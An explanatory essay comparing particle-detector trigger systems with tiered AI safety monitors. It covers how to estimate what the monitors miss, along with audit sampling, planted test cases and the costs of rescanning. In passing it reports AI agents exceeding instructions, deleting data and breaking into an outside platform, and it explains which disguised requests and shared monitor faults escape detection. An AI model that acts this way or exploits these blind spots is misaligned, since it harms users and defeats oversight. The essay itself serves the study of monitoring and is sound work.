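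Physicists tested the method by comparing predicted and recorded rates for 957 High-Level Trigger rules. Most predictions matched the recorded rates within the statistical uncertainty, which averaged 10% per rule for the predictions. A few predictions were too low, partly because of the Level-1 rules that had supplied the sample.

### AI outputs reviewed at random

If the invented developer set aside 30 of its 300 daily reviews for random outputs, and one output in 100,000 were harmful, reviewers would find a harmful one about every nine years. They would find one even less often if they sampled only rejected outputs. With thresholds that fit the review budget, the filters miss 24 harmful outputs a day, and reviewers would need 38 years to find one of them.

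Finding nothing also proves little. If a share *p* of outputs is harmful, the chance that *n* random reviews include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the prevalence, with 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a year of random review finds no harmful outputs, *n* is 10,950 and the limit is 0.027%, or about 2,700 harmful outputs a day, while the true number is 100. To bring the limit down to 100, the staff would have to spend all 300 daily reviews on random outputs for 1,000 days. Random review can detect only common problems, such as a harm that affects one output in 100, which would turn up about every three days at 30 random reviews a day.

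A language model can read a much larger sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how the company took conversations representative of recent traffic, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 0.047% of the model's answers, about one in 2,100, would violate its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time and that the test cannot fully reproduce real conditions. In earlier research, though, the method could predict whether a model's rate of bad behaviour would rise greatly.

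Automatic labels are less reliable for rarer harms. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 100 outputs for every harmful one in the sample. People therefore have to check the outputs it flags.

In the invented stream, the first tier rejects 9.9 million outputs a day, of which five are harmful. Suppose the second tier checks a random 50,000 of these rejects, increasing its normal workload by half. The sample would include a harmful output about once every 40 days. If the second tier flags 80% of these, it catches about seven a year. If it also wrongly flags 0.02% of the sample, a lower rate than usual because most of these outputs are plainly harmless, reviewers have 10 extra flags a day to check. If reviewers instead read 10 randomly chosen rejects a day, they would find a harmful output about once every 540 years.

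### Sampling near the threshold

The other 19 missed outputs a day are ones that the second tier reads and rejects. Twenty random reviews a day among its rejects would find one about every 260 days. But the second tier has scored all of these outputs, and the harmful ones should be most common just below the threshold. The developer can review more outputs there and correct for the uneven sampling as ATLAS does. If πᵢ is the probability that the audit would select output *i*, then:

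estimated number missed = Σ 1/πᵢ

standard error ≈ √( Σ 1/πᵢ² )

Both sums run over the harmful outputs the audit finds. The second formula applies when the probabilities are small. An output that had a 1 in 29 chance of selection counts as 29.

The table combines this audit with the second tier's reading of 50,000 first-tier rejects. The top row shows the 290 outputs that the developer lost by raising the second threshold to fit the budget. The split between the next two rows is invented.

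| Rejected outputs | Number a day | Truly harmful | Audited a day | Weight per find | Finds in a year | Estimated missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second tier, highest scores | 290 | 9.5 | 10, by people | 29 | 120 | 9.5 |
| Second tier, next highest | 2,900 | 6 | 10, by people | 290 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Second tier, all others | 96,600 | 3.5 | None | | | |
| First tier | 9.9 million | 5 | 50,000, by the second tier | 198 | 7 | 3.8 |

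The filters miss an estimated 19.7 harmful outputs a day, with a standard error of 2.8 and a 95% interval of about 14 to 25. Since they flag 76 harmful outputs a day, their estimated recall is 79%, with an interval of 75% to 84%. The true recall is 76%.

Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the eight finds that count as 290 each. The estimate is also biased low because it omits the 3.5 harmful outputs a day in the unaudited row and the one that the second tier fails to recognise among the first tier's rejects. Any mistakes by the reviewers would lower it further.

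Auditing the missing row by hand would not help much. At one review a day, finding one missed output would take about 76 years and would then raise that year's estimate by 265 missed outputs a day. A stronger model could read a large sample of these outputs instead. ATLAS has less trouble with this because the kinds of events that its other rules rarely select are very common. Its enhanced-bias sample includes some purely random events to cover those kinds, and even a small random sample contains plenty of them.

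The audit uses 30 reviews a day, so the staff would leave some flags unread and find perhaps one or two fewer harmful outputs. A year is also a long time to wait for an estimate when models and users change within months. After one month, the standard error would be about 10 a day, so the developer could detect only a large increase in missed harm.

### Events that another rule saved

Physicists can also measure a rule's efficiency with events that a looser rule recorded. ATLAS calls this the bootstrap method. To test a photon rule with a high threshold, physicists take events from a rule with a lower threshold and find the fraction that also satisfy the stricter rule. They then measure the looser rule's efficiency against a still looser rule or an unbiased sample, and multiply the efficiencies.

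An AI developer can easily do the first step. In the invented stream, the stricter second threshold keeps 89% of the harmful outputs that the looser one passes (76 of 85.5). The last step is hard because no unbiased sample of AI outputs contains enough harmful outputs.

Physicists can also test one trigger on events that a different trigger recorded. If a muon causes ATLAS to record an event that also contains energetic jets, they can check whether the jet rule would have accepted it. An AI developer can similarly test its filters on harmful outputs it learns about by other means, such as a complaint or a police inquiry. If it learns of 50 such outputs and its filters had flagged 40, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%.

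This works only if the other route is not biased towards cases that the filters catch easily. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged everything that employees had reported, but employees may mainly notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which a monitor should also catch. Some harms are rarely reported; for example, a person who gets help with a weapon has no reason to complain.

### Tag-and-probe

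Tag-and-probe solves the selection problem with particles that come in pairs. A Z boson, for example, can decay into two muons. Physicists choose events in which one muon, the tag, satisfied the trigger by itself, so ATLAS would have recorded the event whether or not the other muon satisfied it. They then look for the second muon, the probe, in the full record. If the two together have the mass of a Z boson, the probe is very likely a real muon. The share of probes that also satisfied the trigger is the trigger's recall.

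With this method, ATLAS found that Level-1 recall in 2022 for muons above 25 GeV was about 60% in the central part of the detector and 80% towards its ends. The High-Level Trigger kept nearly all the muons that Level-1 had passed. A physicist who looked only at events that reached the second tier would therefore have thought the muon trigger was almost perfect, even though it was losing about 40% of central muons.

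The method is harder to apply to tau leptons, heavier relatives of the muon, because jets can look like them. In *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects*, the tag is an electron or muon and the probe is a tau candidate, but a large minority of the candidates may be something else. ATLAS estimates this background and subtracts it:

recall = (passing events − background among them) / (all selected events − background among them)

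Suppose 1,000 selected events include 400 background events, and 600 of the 1,000 pass the trigger, including 60 background events. Subtracting the background leaves 600 signal events, of which 540 passed. The trigger's recall is therefore 90%, although only 60% of all the selected events passed. ATLAS measured a recall of 90–98% for taus well above the threshold.

CMS runs special monitoring rules that require both a muon and a tau candidate. *High-level hadronic tau lepton triggers of the CMS experiment in proton-proton collisions* (2026) reports a test of the tag-and-probe method on simulated events, where physicists know the true recall. The method's estimate matched the true recall within the uncertainties.

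For AI outputs, the closest equivalent of a Z boson may be a malicious account. Staff use one confirmed harmful output, the tag, to identify the account, then read its other outputs as probes. If one in ten of these is harmful, 30 reviews a day would find three harmful outputs a day, while 30 random reviews a day would find one in nine years. If the filters found the tag, the developer must leave it out of the calculation because it would always count as a success.

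Two muons from a Z boson usually fly into different parts of the detector, so the trigger's success in catching one has little bearing on whether it catches the other. Requests from the same account are not independent in this way, because someone who has learned to disguise harmful requests may disguise all of them. In that case the account never supplies a tag, and the measured recall applies only to careless attackers.

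OpenAI's results for its GPT-5.6 cybersecurity monitor suggest how large this error can be. Checking prompts as well as answers raised recall by only 0.8 percentage points, so the monitor apparently rarely caught the prompt when it missed the answer. If the figures cover the same conversations, using prompts as tags and answers as probes would give an estimated recall of 99% for answers, although the true figure was about 80%. A tag that comes from outside the filters, such as a police inquiry, should reduce the bias.

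### Simulated signal and planted harm

Physicists can't apply tag-and-probe to a particle that may not exist, so they simulate its signal. To choose thresholds for the muon-detector showers, CMS simulated Higgs-like bosons decaying into long-lived particles, with 40,000 events for each version of the model. CMS used these events to estimate how much signal each threshold would keep, and the zero-bias data to estimate how much background it would let in.

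Physicists use familiar particles to check such simulations. Recall for central muons was higher in ATLAS's simulation than in tag-and-probe measurements, because the simulation modeled some faulty detector chambers as working again. ATLAS corrects for such differences with a scale factor, the measured recall divided by the simulated recall. For taus above the threshold, these factors ranged from 0.95 to 1.05, with an uncertainty of 2–3%.

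The same approach extends to rarer processes. *Configuration, Performance, and Commissioning of the ATLAS b-jet Triggers* (2025) compares simulated and real top-quark events, which contain many jets from bottom quarks, and uses simulation to estimate recall for pairs of Higgs bosons. This is reasonable because a detector responds to a particle the same way wherever the particle came from. CMS had a harder task because few known processes resemble its showers, so it used ordinary muons that radiate energy in the detector as a substitute.

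An AI developer can write harmful outputs, or have a model generate them, and count how many the filters flag. With 1,000 test cases, chance would rarely shift the measured recall by more than three percentage points. The developer can make the cases more realistic by inserting harmful passages into real conversations, as ATLAS overlays its simulated collisions on zero-bias events to reproduce the background. Planting the test cases in the live stream also tests the queue and the reviewers.

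The larger uncertainty is whether the filters respond to invented harm as they do to real harm. OpenAI tested its models on cybersecurity requests from real traffic and on synthetic ones, and reported how often the answers complied with its policy. These are the failure rates:

| Model | Real requests | Synthetic requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 13.4% | 7.0% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 3.4% | 0.7% | 4.9 |
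| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.7 |

All three models did better on synthetic requests. These results are for the models rather than the monitors, and the two sets may cover different kinds of request. But the ratio between results on the two sets varies so much between models that a correction measured on one model would be badly wrong for another. By contrast, ATLAS's tau corrections stay within 5% of 1.

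OpenAI chose some of its real test cases because its classifiers had flagged them, so those cases can't show what the classifiers miss.

Common violations could serve some of the purpose that Z bosons serve in physics. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample of 100,000 answers would include about 47 that violate the harassment policy. A developer could compare a filter's recall on these with its recall on synthetic harassment. However, the resulting correction may not apply to biological weapons, because harassment and weapons advice share few features that a classifier could respond to. A muon, by contrast, is the same particle whether it comes from a Z boson or something unknown.

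Misses are easier to estimate for agents, because some of their actions leave a record outside the monitor. A developer can use server logs to find out that an agent deleted a shared file or sent data to an outside address, whether or not the monitor flagged it. The developer could then compare real and planted incidents of the same type. Harmful advice in a chat usually leaves no such record.

### Fifty-two real cases

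Auto mode's classifier missed about nine of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test, or 17%. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 600 cases to measure a rate near 17% to within three percentage points.

The classifier missed 5.7% of the 1,000 synthetic data leaks, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But some of the difference may arise because leaking data and exceeding a user's instructions are different kinds of behaviour, rather than because the leaks were synthetic. In Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of the planted dangerous commands.

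These intervals account only for chance, and the way Anthropic collected the 52 cases could matter just as much. Each came from a session in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing, and they may also be harder for the classifier to catch. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the first stage, so that stage's 6.6% miss rate probably understates the rate on new cases.

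### When both tiers share a fault

Using the second tier to check the first tier's rejects takes little effort, but it cannot reveal faults the tiers share. Suppose that neither tier recognises 10 of the invented stream's 100 harmful outputs, and that the first tier also misses five others. The first tier's true recall is 85%. If the second tier recognises everything except those 10, a complete check of the rejects would find only the five, and the developer would calculate a recall of 85 out of 90, or 94%. A larger sample would narrow the interval around this estimate without correcting the error.

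Auto mode is especially vulnerable to this problem because its two stages share a model and nearly all of their input. If the first stage allows an action because it wrongly concludes that the user consented, the second may well make the same mistake when it checks the decision.

ATLAS can detect faults in its muon trigger because the muon detector has separate chambers for triggering and for precise tracking. The tracking chambers still record a muon that passes through a dead trigger chamber, so physicists can see that the trigger missed it. An AI auditor likewise needs information that neither tier used. For overeager actions, the user is often the best source. Anthropic could ask a sample of users after their sessions whether they had wanted the agent to do what the classifier allowed.

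## Designs that drop a tier or delay its decision

The second tier cannot catch a harmful output that the first tier has rejected. One remedy is to remove the first tier and run the better filter on everything. LHCb's physicists did something close to this in their last upgrade, and OpenAI now monitors every run in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools. Another is to store more and decide later. Whether either makes sense depends on which limit the first tier was meant to address.

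### Why LHCb removed its hardware trigger

Until 2018, LHCb had a hardware trigger in front of two software stages. It could pass at most 1 million crossings a second, selected by simple signs such as the energy particles left in the calorimeter.

This worked less well as the beams became more intense. More collisions produce more of the decays physicists want, but they also push more ordinary crossings over any given threshold. Once the trigger reaches its cap, physicists have to raise the threshold. If doubling the collision rate requires a threshold that halves recall, LHCb records no more of the wanted decays than before.

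Gligorov and Doglioni reproduce a graph of this effect for four kinds of decay. As the beams intensify, yields level off for the three that produce light hadrons (particles made of quarks, such as pions) or a photon. The yield of the fourth, which physicists recognise by a pair of muons, keeps growing because muons are rare enough that their threshold can stay low.

The hardware lacked the most useful information, so better tuning could not have solved the problem. Particles with a bottom quark travel a short way before they decay, so the tracks of their decay products miss the collision point by around 100 micrometres. A calorimeter can't detect such a small gap. LHCb needed tracks for its first decision, so it had to read out the whole detector at every crossing.

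It now does so 30 million times a second, producing about 4 terabytes of data a second. About 500 graphics processors reconstruct the tracks and cut the rate to about 1 million events a second, so each processor handles an average of 60,000 crossings a second. Evans and colleagues report that the broad selections catch 65–95% of bottom-quark decays at this output rate, with beams about five times as intense as before the upgrade. They also report that physicists can now write selections for new ideas much more easily.

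ATLAS and CMS could not simply copy this design. An LHCb crossing takes up about 130 kilobytes, less than a tenth of an ATLAS event. LHCb also covers only a cone on one side of the collision point, so its readout cables can run outside the region where it measures particles. ATLAS and CMS surround the collision point, so extra cables would lie in the path of the particles.

### A buffer between the software stages

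LHCb still has two tiers, but only the first has to keep up with the collisions. The first tier writes its output to a 30-petabyte disk buffer, and the second processes that output days or sometimes weeks later.

The delay improves the decision because it gives physicists time to use fresh data to work out the exact positions of detector parts, which shift slightly over time. The second stage can then reconstruct events as accurately as the later analysis would.

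The delay also reduces the number of computers needed. Protons collide for only about half of the LHC's operating time, so the second stage can catch up during the other half. It needs to process only about 500,000 events a second, even though the first stage passes on 1 million a second during collisions. If events average 130 kilobytes, the backlog grows by about 65 gigabytes a second during collisions, and the buffer would take about five days of uninterrupted collisions to fill.

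An AI developer could use quiet hours in the same way. In the invented stream, the second tier reads about 100,000 outputs a day. Suppose two thirds of them arrive during the eight busiest hours. The second tier would have to read about 8,300 an hour to keep up, but only about 4,200 an hour if it could finish the work overnight. The developer would then need about half the hardware, but the second tier would reach some outputs many hours late.

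### When a first tier pays for itself

For an AI monitor, the usual reason for a first tier is cost. Let *c*₁ be the cost of running the first tier on one output, *c*₂ the cost of running the second, and *q* the share of outputs that the first passes on. Two tiers cost an average of *c*₁ + *qc*₂ per output, and the second tier alone costs *c*₂. Two tiers are therefore cheaper when:

*c*₁ < (1 − *q*) *c*₂

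In the invented stream, the first tier passes on 1% of outputs, so it saves money if it costs less than 99% as much per output as the second. A probe costs almost nothing compared with a reasoning model, so the saving is almost 99%. But the developer misses the 5% of harmful outputs that the first tier rejects.

Most filters pass this test easily. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 11% as much computation per token as one with 70 billion, so using it as a first tier would reduce total computation if it rejected more than 11% of the stream. But the formula assumes that the tiers share no work. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second stage reuses most of the first stage's processing of the input, so stopping early saves the computation for reasoning but not for processing the input.

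The test is so easy to pass that it seldom settles whether to have a first tier. A developer also needs to know the cost of finding the harmful outputs that the first tier rejects. If the second tier cost a tenth of a cent per output (an invented price), reading the other 9.9 million outputs would cost about $9,900 a day. The second tier would recognise perhaps 80% of the harmful outputs among them, as in the earlier audit.

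| Case | Harmful outputs the first tier rejects per day | Extra ones the second tier finds | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented stream, first-tier recall 95% | 5 | 4 | $2,500 |
| Same stream, first-tier recall 43% | 57 | 46 | $220 |
| Harm in 0.063% of outputs, first-tier recall 95% | 314 | 251 | $39 |

The 43% in the second row is the recall that McKenzie and colleagues measured for their probe at a 1% false positive rate. The prevalence in the last row comes from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Some of those flags may be wrong, and misbehaviour may be rarer or more common outside the company. But if agents misbehave anywhere near that often, reading everything takes far less work per discovery than it does for a harm that affects one output in 100,000.

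Paying $2,500 is a lot to find one insulting message but very little to prevent a break-in at a hospital. The first tier is therefore easiest to justify when the harm is rare and mild, or when the tier has high recall for it.

Dropping the first tier also increases the reviewers' workload. If the second tier wrongly flags 0.02% of the extra 9.9 million outputs, it adds about 1,980 false flags a day to catch four more harmful outputs, and the staff can review only 300 outputs a day. The developer would have to raise the second threshold, which could easily make the system miss more than four harmful outputs that it would otherwise have caught. A better design would keep the probe's score and send an output with a low score to a reviewer only if the reasoning model is very confident that it is harmful.

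### Monitoring every tool-using run of GPT-6 Astra

Unlike LHCb, which removed its first tier, OpenAI has added one. In March 2026, the company's monitor for employees' coding agents still had no first tier that used little compute. In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company extended its monitoring to much more of its internal work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the new system first runs activation classifiers on every token the model writes. These pass suspicious cases to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last.

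OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between tasks. If the classifiers used almost no computing and investigating a run took as much as the run itself, the 20% would cover investigating one run in five. If an investigation took five times as much, it would cover one in 25. OpenAI gives only the total, so the real share could be quite different. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors, and said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

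When OpenAI released Astra in September, it added misalignment monitoring to all of the model's tool-using work for customers, "with significant compute cost". The monitor examines the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data or sending it somewhere without permission.

"All" describes which runs the system covers. It does not mean that an expensive model reads every one of them from beginning to end. Inside the company, a cheap filter does come first: in October, OpenAI still listed activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. For customers' use, the answer is less certain. The system card for Astra does not list the external monitor's stages, but it describes the system as an extension of the internal approach. The external monitor therefore probably starts with probes too. (OpenAI's separate monitor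 for biological and cyber misuse definitely has two tiers.)

Restricting the monitor to runs with tools is a filter that requires no extra computation. An agent with tools can do damage directly, while a model that only writes text needs a person to act on what it writes. OpenAI also doesn't apply the monitor to its older Chat Completions interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. In its newer interface, the monitor can check requests that aren't linked to earlier ones, but it can't piece them together into one conversation or stop that conversation automatically.

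OpenAI says that the main value of this monitoring is to show how its models misbehave, and that protection is an additional benefit. That is a reason to cover every run, but not to send each one through all the stages. Running probes on everything and giving investigators a random sample might reveal the kinds of misbehaviour nearly as well.

### Smaller records and later processing

ATLAS and CMS kept their hardware triggers but found two ways to save more of the events the hardware passes on. One is to store less about each event, which ATLAS calls trigger-level analysis and CMS calls scouting. The High-Level Trigger has already reconstructed the jets and muons to make its decision, so the experiment saves those results and discards the raw data.

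Toffolin reports that such a record takes up 4.5 kilobytes at ATLAS, compared with 1.5 megabytes for a full event. In 2022, ATLAS saved up to 6,000 of these records a second, twice the target rate for full events, using less than 1% of the bandwidth.

The other way is to save the full event and postpone the work on it. CMS normally starts to reconstruct new data after about 48 hours. When it has more events than its computers can handle that promptly, it "parks" the rest on tape until computers are free, for example between runs. ATLAS does the same with what it calls delayed streams. *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* gives typical figures for 2018, from which the size of an event follows:

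| CMS data in 2018 | Events per second | Megabytes per second | Size of an event | Full reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 MB | After about two days |
| Parked | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.7 MB | When computers are free |
| Scouting | 5,000 | 40 | 8 kB | Never |

Scouting saves bandwidth, storage and later computing, while parking saves only prompt computing and uses twice as much bandwidth as the standard data. Neither method can recover an event that Level-1 has rejected.

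CMS first tried scouting in the last weeks of 2011. More intense beams had forced it to raise its jet thresholds, so it could no longer detect lighter new particles that might decay into two jets. Small records let it lower the thresholds again. Gligorov and Doglioni report that this extended the search from masses of about 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) down to 500 GeV, and that ATLAS reached 450 GeV in the same way.

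The drawback is that physicists cannot reconstruct a scouting event again. If they find a fault in the trigger software or write a better algorithm, they can apply the improvement to parked events but not to scouting records. Scouting depends on the trigger's reconstruction being nearly as good as the final one. LHCb, whose second stage already works at that quality, uses reduced records for most of its physics. It can also save extra details that an analysis will need, such as other tracks from the same collision.

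### Rescanning stored transcripts

Text takes up so little space that an AI developer can store every output in full. If an output in the invented stream averages 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes, a day's 10 million outputs take up 40 gigabytes. ATLAS recorded that much in about nine seconds. Transcripts of agents' work can be hundreds of times longer, but they would still fit on a modest number of disks. The developer can therefore park everything, including the outputs its first tier rejected, and rescan it all when a better monitor is available.

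Stored outputs that the second tier has read are much more worth rescanning than those it has not. Of the 24 harmful outputs that the filters miss each day, 19 are among the roughly 100,000 that the second tier has read, and five are among the other 9.9 million. At a tenth of a cent per reading, rescanning 90 days of the smaller group would cost about $9,000 and cover 1,710 missed harmful outputs. Rescanning the larger group would cost about $890,000 and cover 450.

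To apply a new probe to old text, the developer has to run the model again to recreate its activations. For Llama-3.3-70B, that takes nearly nine times as much computing as having an 8-billion-parameter language model read the text. Saving the activations from one layer would avoid the rerun but take up about 160 terabytes of storage a day. For rescanning, a small language model is probably the better first tier.

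Reviewer time limits rescanning more than storage does. If the new monitor found half of the 1,710 harmful outputs and one in four of its flags were correct, it would produce about 3,400 flags, which would occupy the whole review team for more than 11 days. CMS can work through its parked data while the LHC is off, but AI traffic has no such year-long break, so the developer would have to hire temporary staff or review only the most serious flags.

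### Text that nobody may keep

A developer may also have no right to store the text. European Union law, for example, allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. Safety monitoring may qualify, but it does not justify keeping every conversation indefinitely in case a better monitor is built. Stored conversations can also leak, so a long archive puts the many users who did nothing wrong at risk.

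Some of OpenAI's business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the company does not keep their prompts and answers. Its monitor still checks these customers' agents while they work. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that if the monitor stops such a conversation, the user gets no detailed explanation and can't resume it. As with Level-1, anything the monitor misses in this traffic is gone.

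A reduced record could recover part of what is lost. If the agreement allows it, a developer could keep the monitor's scores and the category of concern without the text. The developer could then see whether flags are becoming more common but, like a physicist with scouting data, could not go back and check whether they were right. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes similar alerts. An alert identifies the request and may name a category of concern, but it contains no transcript, and with zero retention it may also omit the category. OpenAI advises customers to keep the records they need themselves. Customers that do so can investigate an alert or rescan their own transcripts later.

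### Harm that comes before the decision

LHCb can wait weeks to judge a collision because nothing depends on the answer in the meantime. An AI agent that is deleting files does damage whether or not anyone has judged it yet, and stopping it later does not undo that damage. OpenAI's monitor for Astra runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, and the company warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

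For its internal work, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they should pause the work, so an agent could do a great deal in the hour between detection and the pause.

The value of a late discovery depends on the harm. A developer that finds a months-old request for help with a biological weapon can still close the account and alert the authorities, since building a weapon takes time. It may also be able to warn the owner of a computer that an agent broke into. If an agent has published someone's medical records, a later review can do little for that person, but it may help the developer prevent the next case.

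Serious, irreversible actions therefore need a decision before they happen. OpenAI recommends that its customers keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. But in Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's classifier, which also decides before the action happens, blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. The agent has to wait for the classifier, so a quick first stage that clears most actions in a single token is useful even when computing is cheap.
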